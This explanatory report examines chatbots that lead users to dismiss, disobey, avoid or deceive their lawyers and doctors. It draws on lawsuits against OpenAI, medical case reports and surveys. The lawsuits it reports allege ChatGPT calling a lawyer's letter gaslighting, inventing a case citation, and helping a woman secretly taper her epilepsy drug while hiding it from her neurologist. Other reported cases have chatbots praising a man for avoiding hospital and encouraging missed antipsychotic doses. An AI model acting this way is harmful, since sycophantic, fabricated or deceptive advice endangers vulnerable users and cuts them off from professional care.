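# Chatbots that persuade users to abandon their lawyers, doctors or advisers

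## What it means for a chatbot to displace a professional

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about law, medicine, money and mental health. Many people who ask them already have a lawyer, doctor, therapist or financial adviser, and some use the chatbot to check what that professional told them.

In a hypothetical case, a woman hires a lawyer to contest her dismissal from a job. The lawyer writes that the employer's offer is fair and that she would probably do worse at trial. Disappointed, she pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks whether her lawyer is misleading her. The chatbot calls two sentences dismissive and describes the letter as pressure to settle. She fires the lawyer that evening. Nobody could tell from the letter alone whether the lawyer was lazy or right.

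In a similar dispute in US federal court, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a former claimant who allegedly showed the chatbot her lawyer's letter and then fired him.

### Four forms of displacement

Displacement means that, after advice from a chatbot, a user dismisses, disobeys, avoids or deceives a professional they already have. The client in the hypothetical dismissed hers. A patient who halves the dose their doctor set but keeps seeing the doctor is disobeying. A patient who avoids the doctor keeps them in name but cancels a scan, or doesn't phone about a new symptom because a chatbot's answer described it as harmless. A patient who stops taking their tablets but tells the doctor they are still taking them is deceiving the doctor.

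The four forms overlap, since a patient who disobeys a doctor may also have to deceive them to stay in treatment. Deception is arguably the most dangerous form because the deceived doctor keeps giving advice based on information that is no longer true. A lawyer who loses a client at least knows it and can send a warning about the next deadline.

The definition requires only that the user acted after the chatbot's advice, even if the advice didn't cause the action. A client who has half decided to leave may open a chatbot looking for permission. Showing that the chatbot's answer caused the client to leave would require knowing what the client would have done without it. The definition also applies regardless of whether the chatbot or the professional was right. A patient who stops a drug after a correct warning about an interaction has disobeyed the doctor, and may be better off.

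### Second opinions and other near neighbours

A second opinion can contain exactly the same disagreement as advice that displaces a professional, but the user weighs it with the first professional's advice and keeps the relationship. Medicine has long accepted this practice. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed sixty publications and defined it as a patient's search for independent guidance from another physician in the same specialty, "often with the intention of returning to the original provider".

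That review gives good reason not to treat a challenge to one's own doctor as a mistake. In the studies it covers, second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12 to 69 percent of cases. In a German group of 584 cancer patients, at least a fifth would not have received fully guideline-based recommendations if they had stopped at the first consultation. The range is too wide to put much trust in any single figure, and patients who seek second opinions are not a random sample. A changed recommendation is also not always a better one. In a US survey of 238 men with prostate cancer, recommendations for surgery rose from 71 percent at the first opinion to 91 percent at the second, even for low-risk disease. Still, first opinions are incomplete often enough to be worth checking.

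Some patients already use chatbots for that kind of check. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients compared chatbot answers with what their physicians had explained. They trusted the chatbot more when it agreed with the physician and less when it didn't, so they still used the physician as the standard. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked chatbots about their health. One had a flare-up of gum disease late at night and learned from a chatbot that irrigation might relieve it. The dentist recommended extraction the next day. The patient dreaded extraction and asked whether they could try irrigation first. The dentist, who could examine the tooth, agreed and did it.

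Other people turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with the company's chatbot, mentions users who said they came to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on people who confide in language models, adds lack of time and fear of being judged as reasons. In these cases the chatbot displaces no professional, whereas a client who fires her lawyer gives up help she already had. The fair comparison for these users is therefore with no advice at all. Even a mediocre answer could be a gain by that standard, though whether it is one remains unclear, at least in law.

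Cost blurs this line somewhat, because it also affects people who already have a professional. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, Davies (2026), a Kansas defence lawyer, describes clients who sometimes send twenty pages of chatbot research when they have one question. These clients are still consulting their lawyer, though in an expensive way. A client who stops phoning because calls cost money, and acts on the chatbot's answers instead, has begun to avoid the lawyer.

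Harm to someone who had no professional in the matter is a separate case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports a family's claim that a college student overdosed after following a chatbot's advice on mixing substances. That allegation concerns the quality of the advice and would be just as serious if the student had never seen a doctor.

### Two borderline cases

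Many of the patients whom Ding and Wang interviewed hid their use of AI from their doctors. One feared that the doctor would take it as distrust and "then treat me differently". This concealment falls just outside displacement. The patients reported their symptoms, asked their questions and listened to the replies, hiding only where the questions had come from, so the doctor could still judge everything that bore on treatment. It would count as displacement if a patient hid something they *did* on the chatbot's advice, such as skipping a dose, because the doctor would then misread whatever followed. Davies similarly advises clients who have already acted on a chatbot's answer to tell their lawyer what they did. Concealment may also be unnecessary, since the patients who did mention AI generally got fuller explanations.

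In the other, harder case, an interviewee had radiating pain, and a chatbot raised shingles as a possible cause. The first physician saw no rash and recommended an additional breast examination. Another physician later confirmed that shingles can produce such pain, and no breast disease was found. The interviewee trusted the first physician less afterward.

The chatbot's suggestion proved correct, and the patient's relationship with the first physician suffered. This still looks like a second opinion rather than displacement, because the patient took the disagreement to another physician and kept looking for medical confirmation. If the patient had stopped seeing the first physician because of the chatbot's answer, that would have been displacement, even though the answer was right. The first physician didn't necessarily make a mistake, since checking for breast disease and finding none can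 be sensible medicine.

### What the relationship supplies besides information

A client who replaces a professional with a chatbot loses more than a source of information, so something is lost even if the chatbot's information is better. The fullest account of this loss comes from law. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal help into test conversations, ran them on 23 chatbot models, and asked four attorneys to read ten transcripts each.

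The attorneys' most general complaint was that the chatbots had not asked for relevant facts. One of the personal-injury specialists said that laypeople "just focus on broken bones", so a lawyer asks about head injuries the client hasn't mentioned; the transcripts lacked those questions. In the foreclosure conversations, the user wanted to stop a forced sale of the home, and the chatbots suggested ways to do so, including bankruptcy. The reviewing attorney would have started with the owner's finances and whether a delay would help, for instance by leaving time to sell the house at a better price. A doctor's examination and a lawyer's access to the file serve the same purpose as these questions. There were only four reviewers, and lawyers have a stake in the outcome. The test also fixed the user's messages in advance, so a chatbot that asked a good question would have received no answer.

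Lawyers also owe their clients loyalty and must keep their secrets, and in most circumstances a court cannot force them to reveal what a client told them in seeking advice. A chatbot company has no such professional duties. The immigration attorney in the same review was alarmed by an answer that requested the user's visa history and arrest record, facts a lawyer would need and have a duty to protect. The client in the hypothetical took a similar risk when she pasted in her lawyer's letter.

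A user who replaces a professional with a chatbot may also lose follow-up and legal recourse. A doctor sees the patient again and changes a treatment that hasn't worked. A language model on its own retains nothing between one call and the next, as *Irresponsible Counselors* points out. Many developers have added memory, but an ordinary chatbot still does nothing until the user comes back. If a lawyer's advice is negligent, the client can sue for malpractice and the profession can suspend the lawyer's licence. Escher and colleagues note that a person without a licence generally cannot commit legal malpractice, because no lawyer-client relationship exists to create the duty.

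These duties differ between professions. Someone who sells investments may owe a customer much less than a lawyer owes a client. A hurried professional may also do little of what the duties require. Ding and Wang's interviewees often asked a chatbot to explain a diagnosis because the consultation had been too short for the doctor to do so.

### How a chatbot comes to give advice

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes the text so far, computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, including legal textbooks and many forum posts by people who are furious with their lawyers.

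The next stage turns this text predictor into something that answers questions. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict those preferences, and developers then adjust the model until its answers score well. Some companies use a model for part of the grading. To improve Claude's advice on relationships, Anthropic had it produce two answers to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

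Developers can also reward answers in mathematics or code for being correct, but they have no correct answer to check against when a chatbot advises someone on whether to accept a settlement offer. Raters judge how the advice looks when they read it, and nobody later checks how the case ended.

Company policy also shapes what chatbots say. Anthropic's 2023 principles, as quoted by Escher and colleagues, favoured the answer that least gave the impression of specific legal advice and suggested asking a lawyer instead. The 2026 version describes a chatbot that can be like a friend with the knowledge of a doctor, lawyer and financial adviser. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health questions and found that 95 percent of the answers to patients and caregivers still recommended consulting a professional. But that advice suits people who don't already have one. A user who has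 just been asking whether her lawyer is misleading her may well take "consult a lawyer" as a suggestion to find a different one.

Whatever its training, the model usually works from a one-sided account, in which the user describes a dispute or illness without the professional's file, examination or reasons. In an example from Davies, a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract, and the chatbot cites the right paragraph of the agreement. She never mentions an email in which she agreed to wait another week, because she doesn't know that it matters. The answer could be accurate about the contract and still lead her into a breach. The pasted letter in the hypothetical makes the client's account a little less one-sided, since it contains some of the lawyer's own words, but it leaves out the file behind them. The client's question also already contained an accusation.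 Lawyers and doctors start from the client's version too, but they can order a test or read what the other side has filed.

A one-sided account makes sycophancy more likely, meaning that a model agrees with or praises the user more than the facts warrant. Anthropic gives the example of a model that agrees a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side. Human ratings are one plausible cause, since raters who like being agreed with will reward agreement. Experimenters have since measured how such answers affect readers. If the lawyer really did mislead the client, saying so is not sycophantic, and a chatbot that always sided with the professional would fail patients whose doctors had missed something.

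Calibration is the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. If a chatbot's answers sound 90 percent sure, about nine in ten of them should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is right 60 percent of the time and sounds 60 percent sure is well calibrated, while one that is right 85 percent of the time but always sounds certain is not. Calibration matters more for advice than for most things people get from a computer, because users can rarely judge the quality of advice directly. *Irresponsible Counselors* draws on research that treats such advice as a "credence good", whose buyers rely on surface cues such as fluent language and a confident tone. If the tone doesn't match how reliable the advice is, users lose their main cue to its quality.

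A disclaimer does little to make users seek a second opinion. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to a chatbot's medical advice, found that between 50.4 and 88.7 percent of participants, depending on the scenario, said they would seek one when the advice carried a disclaimer, compared with 40.9 to 88.7 percent when it did not. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but other factors evidently influenced participants' answers more than the disclaimer did.

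Different kinds of evidence about displacement establish different things. A complaint shows what a plaintiff alleges, and a case report shows that something happened at least once. Surveys can estimate how common it is, but only from what people remember and are willing to admit. Conversation records show what the chatbot answered but, as Anthropic concedes, not whether the answer changed anyone's mind or whom the user would have asked instead. Experiments can isolate such causal effects, but usually with volunteers who have no case of their own at stake.

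## What the lawsuits allege

The most detailed accounts of chatbots displacing human advisers come from lawsuits against OpenAI. A US civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers allege what happened and argue that the defendant is liable. The events below are therefore allegations, except where a court order, a medical record or a newspaper's own reading of the chats supports them.

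### Dela Torre and her lawyers

Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer. The insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in August 2019 but stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding that she was no longer disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Nippon made a payment, and Dela Torre gave up all claims connected with the policy. The court closed the case "with prejudice", so she could not bring the same claims again.

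A year later, on January 3, 2025, she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that errors and missing documents had shaped the settlement and that she wanted to challenge or reopen it. Probst replied four days later. He denied the errors, reminded her of the release she had signed, and explained that the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon, Dela Torre then uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", or manipulated into doubting her own judgment. ChatGPT allegedly answered that the letter invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility, and that these tactics were gaslighting. She fired Probst and her other lawyers.

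ChatGPT allegedly displaced the lawyer here by dismissing the lawyer's letter. Probst had written that the client had signed a release and that the case was closed for good, and both claims could be checked. As Nippon paraphrases its answer, ChatGPT addressed neither claim and instead judged the letter's tone, though a curt refusal can still be correct.

Probst was right about the result. Dela Torre began representing herself on January 22 and filed a motion to reopen the case. Nippon says ChatGPT drafted it. The motion relied on Rule 60(b) of the federal rules of civil procedure, which lets a court undo a final judgment in a few situations, although Probst's letter, in Nippon's summary, had ruled this out. But the motion misapplied the rule. It accused her own former lawyers of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page, under a part of the rule that covers misconduct by the *opposing*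 party. It also argued that the agreement had reached her late and contained terms she hadn't known about when she signed. On February 13 the judge denied the motion, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit", and held that the settlement was valid.

That order doesn't show that the settlement was good or that her lawyers behaved well. If they did press her to sign a blank page, she may have had a claim against them, and another lawyer could have told her whether to pursue it. She may have been right to distrust her lawyers, even though the remedy she chose had little chance of success.

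ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* says only that Dela Torre went on to file "dozens of motions", but Nippon counted them. In the old case, she followed the motion to reopen with 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. In February 2025 she also sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon as a defendant. By the time Nippon sued OpenAI a year later, that second case had produced 57 filings, made up of 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept some fact without proof, with one document on both lists. Nippon attributes all the filings in both cases to ChatGPT, partly because they share its formatting and cadence and some carry the same scales-of-justice icon.

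The document on both lists also contains an invented citation. Dela Torre cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision in which a federal court in South Carolina refused to send an employee-benefits dispute to arbitration. Nippon's lawyers looked up the volume and page and found cases about unpaid overtime and a missed promotion. When they asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, it summarized the decision and gave the same volume, page and year. Nippon concludes that the case exists only in Dela Torre's papers and in ChatGPT's "mind". That is slightly overstated, because the Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about an arbitration clause. The model may have attached a real name to a false court, date and page. A person without a lawyer would probably find that error harder to catch than a made-up name.

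Dela Torre made other filings that few lawyers would have signed, since courts can punish lawyers for frivolous filings. In one, she demanded Nippon's surveillance records within five days, although the court had closed the case a year earlier. In another, she asked the judge to make Nippon's lawyer prove he had been injured in an accident, after the judge had already given him extra time to respond.

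Even from Nippon's account, it is unclear how much of this ChatGPT caused. Nippon argues that ChatGPT induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, but it also portrays her as acting from "sustained animosity" toward the company. She had told Probst that she wanted to reopen the case before the exchange about gaslighting, so the chatbot may have confirmed a decision she had mostly made. It more plausibly increased the number of filings, since Nippon points out that a layperson with injured hands and elbows could hardly have written so many papers alone.

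Dela Torre is not a party to Nippon's suit against OpenAI. In one of her filings, she described ChatGPT as a tool designed to help people who, like her, represent themselves in court. OpenAI said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

### Bowen Wan and her neurologist

Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, died in February 2026 at 31. Her parents sued OpenAI that October. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT helped their only child taper off her epilepsy medicine and hide this from her doctors.

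The evidence in this case is unusually good because New York Times reporters obtained Wan's complete chat record, so it isn't limited to what her family's lawyers chose to quote. The record runs from February 2023 until her death and contains more than 270,000 messages. The reporters published their findings in *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, so the English quotations are translations.

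She had had epilepsy since her youth, and medicine controlled it until about 2021, when she began to have seizures almost daily. According to *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, other drugs didn't stop them, and her doctors discussed brain surgery. She went on leave from work and rarely left home. In 2023 she started asking ChatGPT about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. By 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week and called it a friend, while her calls with her parents became less frequent.

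Her first plan to deceive her doctor concerned an antidepressant rather than the epilepsy medicine. She worried that the drug would slow her thinking and keep her from returning to programming. ChatGPT compared drugs and doses for her and helped her write to her doctor, a head of a regional epilepsy centre in Seattle, to ask for a change. He agreed to change the drug but thought the dose she wanted was too low to work. Up to this point ChatGPT had been useful, like a second opinion, in helping her raise a reasonable worry with her doctor.

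She then gave ChatGPT the doctor's reply. It suggested letting him prescribe as he thought best. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that Wan asked whether they could cut the pills themselves "without telling the doctor", and that ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that". ChatGPT called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told the New York Times that they had never heard the term.

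In November 2025 Amazon told Wan that it was laying her off, and she had to find another job within months to keep her right to stay in the United States. 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师之死，和ChatGPT的“致命”建议* (2026) describes her fear that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, would affect her speech and thinking in technical interviews. Her complaint about the drug may well have been fair, but her doctor had already shown that he would change a prescription when she asked, and he could have weighed the side effects against the risk of more seizures.

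Instead, ChatGPT drew up a plan that took her from her full daily dose to zero within weeks. Doctors told The New York Times that this was unsafe and could trigger seizures, which is why patients should only stop such a drug under medical supervision. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to hide the plan and told her that worrying symptoms were signs of recovery.

Wan raised concerns about the reduction 158 times, by 凤凰网's count, taken from the newspaper's reporting. Each time, ChatGPT could have sent her back to the doctor who had prescribed the drug. In one reply, it acknowledged that her speech was slow and her sleep poor, and told her that she "must persevere". After she had stopped taking the drug altogether, she asked whether she should start again or go more slowly. ChatGPT told her to take none the next day.

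On the evening of February 11, in the last message she sent, she asked ChatGPT whether her headache resembled the pain of a fever. ChatGPT answered that the headache wasn't dangerous and was a necessary part of recovery. She died in her Seattle home soon afterward. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which a person with epilepsy dies without an injury, drowning or other evident cause.

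Wan's case involves deceiving her neurologist as well as disobeying him. If she had been open with him, he could at least have warned her or looked for a safer way to reduce the dose.

The medical examiner determined how Wan died, but not how much the change in medicine contributed. She had had frequent seizures for years, which already raised her risk of this kind of death, and stopping an anti-seizure drug raises that risk further. Her parents' claim is therefore medically plausible, but no court has tested it, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes. OpenAI responded that it had withdrawn the older model she used and that newer ones have improved.

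### Scott Winters and the hospital

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had reason to look for help beyond his doctors. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in California, alleges that he fell ill in 2022 and that doctors largely dismissed his symptoms at one appointment after another. He was diagnosed only in 2024, with bacterial overgrowth in the small intestine and chronic inflammation of the prostate.

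He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to get medical care and advised him to see a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as his conversations grew longer, and they include a graph of the decline. By March 2025 ChatGPT was telling him which supplements to take in the morning, at midday and in the evening.

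On June 4, 2025, Winters had a dizzy spell at home and sent ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. It ruled out some conditions, called others more likely and mentioned a neurologist only in passing. Four days later a worse spell forced him to abandon a sermon. Church staff called emergency medical personnel, who examined him and told him his condition appeared stable.

He took leave from the church and spent most of his time in a recliner because moving around made him feel faint. After he had spent two years looking for an explanation, ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It listed medicines that might help "with a skilled provider", but added that he could probably recover without any. It also told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend", which gave him a reason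 not to have a doctor check the diagnosis.

On June 10 he couldn't stand. He crawled to the bathroom, then photographed the distance to his recliner from the floor and asked ChatGPT how to get back. It gave him instructions for moving across the floor. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT should have told him to get medical help at once.

In the weeks that followed, ChatGPT allegedly told him that he would need eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious. It also used the language of his faith, describing a set of breathing and stretching exercises as "a form of worship" and suggesting that his fear was "not always the voice of God". When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave" and "physiologically sound". The praise was sycophantic, since ChatGPT had no examination or test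 result to support the medical claim. The religious language probably made the advice harder to question, because a pastor may feel that doubting it means doubting God.

In the hours before he collapsed, Winters asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was "not something dangerous". On the morning of July 13 he had chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath, and called 911. Hospital staff found massive blood clots in both lungs (a pulmonary embolism), and he nearly died.

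His doctors concluded that a lack of movement had probably brought on the clots. One noted that Winters did not have dysautonomia and had diagnosed himself from the internet. The doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused some of the symptoms he had at home. This complicates the claim against ChatGPT, because if clots were already forming when the dizziness began, the advice to rest didn't start the illness. The greater harm would then be that he put off an examination that might have found it. It is hard to judge how much the delay harmed him, because emergency personnel had seen him on June 8 and found nothing urgent.

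Before the embolism, Winters was avoiding doctors. He had seen many over the years, but now asked ChatGPT the questions he might have asked them. The day after the embolism, according to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged him to disobey his doctors, who had recommended a rehabilitation programme. When he wrote that his wife, a registered nurse, was going to make him go, ChatGPT described her advice as "pressure" and warned that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation". It's unclear whether he followed its advice. Occupational therapists did treat him, and they recorded the unreliable information he had received from ChatGPT.

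### Cases with a less certain link to a professional

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her death was reported in the news but doesn't appear to have led to a lawsuit. Her silence came close to deceiving her therapist, who was treating her without knowing what mattered most. Yet people hid such thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and confiding in a chatbot differs from acting on its advice. If talking to the chatbot relieved her enough that she put off telling her therapist, it may have mattered without giving any advice.

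Other suits against OpenAI, like the one over the student's overdose, concern dangerous answers rather than users abandoning a professional. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him on the day he attempted suicide. Counting every such case as displacement would overstate the problem.

### What a complaint can prove

Some allegations in a complaint are more reliable than others. Anyone can confirm from the court order that a judge refused to reopen Dela Torre's case. Messages that a complaint quotes word for word are also fairly strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, because OpenAI can check them against its own records and would expose a forgery. Paraphrases are weaker evidence, such as the summary of the exchange about gaslighting by Nippon, an insurer that took no part in the conversation. Nippon makes all its allegations,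 except those about its own actions, "upon information and belief", which means it believes them but doesn't know them at first hand. The claim that Dela Torre fired her lawyers "as a result" of ChatGPT's answer is weaker still, because it concerns her reasons and she has not testified about them in this suit.

Even accurate quotations can mislead, because the plaintiff's lawyers choose them. Winters used ChatGPT for more than a year, and his complaint focuses on its worst answers. ChatGPT may have told him to see a doctor in other answers, as it did in the one about his thigh. In Wan's case the New York Times could search the whole record, which makes it much less likely that the crucial messages were isolated mistakes. But a newspaper also has to choose what to print, and the 158 concerns are equal to only about 0.06 percent of the 270,000 messages.

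The similarity between the complaints is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Lines, and both complaints open with a striking quotation from ChatGPT. Lawyers who bring several cases against one company tend to look for the same failures in each and describe them in the same terms.

Nobody has cross-examined the plaintiffs yet, and small inconsistencies remain. Tech Justice Law, for instance, says the conversation about rehabilitation took place "only days after" the embolism but dates it to July 14, the next day. That may be a trivial dating error, but defence lawyers would ask whether Winters was well enough to type that day, and what his doctors had told him by then. They would also ask whether Dela Torre had thought about leaving Probst before she opened ChatGPT, and whether Wan had ever discussed a lower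 dose of lamotrigine with her neurologist. Those last two answers could change what the cases mean. An early win in court wouldn't supply them, because a judge deciding whether a suit may go ahead generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

Complaints also can't show how often any of this happens. Winters's lawyers write that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about their health every day. Even if the true number were a hundredth of that, a handful of lawsuits couldn't be used to estimate the risk per user. The cases that reach court are also a biased sample, because people sue over harm. A patient who was correctly warned by a chatbot about a dangerous prescription has no reason to sue the chatbot's maker. Lawsuits therefore can't show whether chatbots are usually right or wrong when they disagree with a professional.

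All three users were ill or in distress before the disputed conversations. Wan had uncontrolled seizures, few people to talk to and a job to find before her visa ran out. Winters had unexplained symptoms and a history of doctors who hadn't listened. Dela Torre had lost her benefits and believed that her own lawyers had let her down. Any of them might have broken with a professional after reading a forum or talking to a friend, which makes it harder to say what would have happened if ChatGPT had answered differently, or not at all. Their vulnerability doesn't excuse a bad answer, and frightened or isolated users may be more likely to act on one.

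The complaints mostly describe models that OpenAI no longer offers. Winters and Wan used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, as Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports. That model had a reputation for sycophancy, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter users even more. That update can't explain these cases, because Dela Torre asked about her lawyer's letter three months before OpenAI withdrew it, and Winters's dizzy spells and Wan's decision to stop her medicine came afterward. Newer models may well handle such conversations better, but any improvement will be slow to show up in lawsuits. Wan's parents sued about eight months after her last message, the shortest delay of the three, and Nippon sued fourteen months after Dela Torre uploaded the letter.

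## Reports from clinics and law offices, and surveys of how common the problem is

Most people who dismiss a professional or go against a professional's advice after asking a chatbot presumably never sue anyone. Medical journals describe a few of these people, and doctors and lawyers tell anecdotes about others. Since 2025, pollsters have come close to measuring how many there are.

### Patients in medical journals

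The medical facts in a published case report are more reliable than those in a legal complaint, because the doctor has usually examined the patient and isn't seeking damages. However, the doctor may know what the chatbot advised only from the patient.

In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed paliperidone, an antipsychotic, raising the dose to 6 mg a day over two weeks. Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and his parents noticed he was becoming more secretive.

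A peer-support worker who had won the patient's trust found a likely reason. The patient was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". When he raised worries about the drug, the chatbot repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

With his and his parents' agreement, the team switched him to a monthly injection, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a tablet. They told him that the chatbot's advice had put his health at risk and that such programs tend to agree with their users, but they didn't argue with him about whether the chatbot was right. They also worked out a plan with him to delete the chat history and see more people in person. After about three months, he held his delusions less firmly and complained that the chatbot had misled him about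 the medicine.

The young man skipped prescribed tablets and apparently let his doctors think he was taking them. They could easily have concluded that the drug had failed and prescribed a stronger one. It is less clear how much the chatbot contributed. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call it a likely contributor and add that he may also have skipped doses because he didn't think he was ill. His recovery doesn't settle the question, because he started the injections, cut back on the chatbot and joined a social group at about the same time. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas don't explain what worried him about paliperidone, which can have unpleasant side effects. He may have had a legitimate complaint that his doctors needed to hear.

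In another case, both the doctor and the chatbot may have reassured the patient too easily. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who had bouts of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who performed it told him this was a harmless after-effect, but he should see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if it happened again. When it did, he asked ChatGPT instead, already suspecting a stroke but hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. The answer relieved him, and he stayed at home.

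About a day later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital's final diagnosis was a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can be a warning sign of a stroke. He recovered fully and went home after two days. Looking back, he called the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible" and the chatbot's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment".

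ChatGPT's advice depended heavily on the question. His chat log, which Saenger and colleagues had, shows that he asked only whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. ChatGPT said that they were, that it was important to tell his doctor, and that in most cases they soon went away. When Saenger and colleagues asked whether the disturbances could be a stroke, ChatGPT told them not to delay seeking medical care.

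In their title, Saenger and colleagues blame ChatGPT for the delay, but the patient also ignored the part of its answer that agreed with his doctor. If he had asked directly about a stroke after the first episode, ChatGPT would probably have been more cautious than the doctor, and rightly so. He used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the case is weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer him today.

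Cases in which the chatbot was right seldom reach journals or courts, because a patient whose chatbot caught a mistake may simply get a different treatment. One interviewee's chatbot suggested the right cause of his or her shingles pain before any physician did, and that case is known only because researchers looked for patients who used AI.

There may be many more such patients. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a survey by Gallup, a polling company, and West Health, a group of healthcare non-profits. Among people who had used AI for health information, 22 percent said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19 percent said it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. These are the users' own judgments, and some of the tests they avoided may have been necessary.

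A chatbot can also bring someone closer to professional care. *Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders might lower the threshold* describes a woman who had coped with social phobia since adolescence by avoiding people, and had never sought a diagnosis or treatment. Her job then forced her into meetings and presentations. She credited ChatGPT's recommendations with a partial recovery, though it might have had other causes, and went to psychiatrists to have it confirmed. She had no therapist to leave, but she saw professionals about her phobia for the first time.

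### What doctors and lawyers report

Patients of Jason Goldman, a Florida internist, have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medicine, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. Because a chatbot had supported their doubts, others questioned vaccines he had recommended. He wonders why patients come to him if they answer his recommendation with "Let me go ask AI".

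The patients who stopped their medicine went against Goldman's advice, but they told him, so he could still argue with them or look for another drug. People stopped taking cholesterol medicine long before chatbots existed, often because of side effects, and Goldman doesn't say how many have stopped since.

Psychiatrists may see a milder version of this problem. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, gives the hypothetical example of a patient who arrives saying "I need lithium" or "ChatGPT says that I have bipolar disorder". This patient has a firm opinion but is still asking the psychiatrist to act on it. The psychiatrist can take a history, assess whether the idea has merit, and explain why or why not.

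Lawyers complain mostly that chatbots inflate clients' hopes. In Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (2026), Dave Jochnowitz, a partner at Outten & Golden, says that ChatGPT is telling clients "You got a killer case". Randall Hood, a personal injury lawyer in South Carolina, says the disconnect "makes people not believe what you're saying". Both lawyers describe clients who stay but discount their advice, which could well be a step toward leaving.

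In *When Clients Bring Their Own AI*, an account on a Canadian bar association's website, the lawyer Ritchie (2026) reports that twice in one week a client pasted Ritchie's confidential legal advice into the free version of ChatGPT and then asked him about the issues it raised. This was a second opinion, since the client brought the answer back to him. Ritchie thought it would probably be a waste of time to explain everything that was wrong with the answer. His frustration is easy to understand, but when a lawyer won't discuss a chatbot's points, a client can't easily tell whether the lawyer finds them too weak or has no answer to them.

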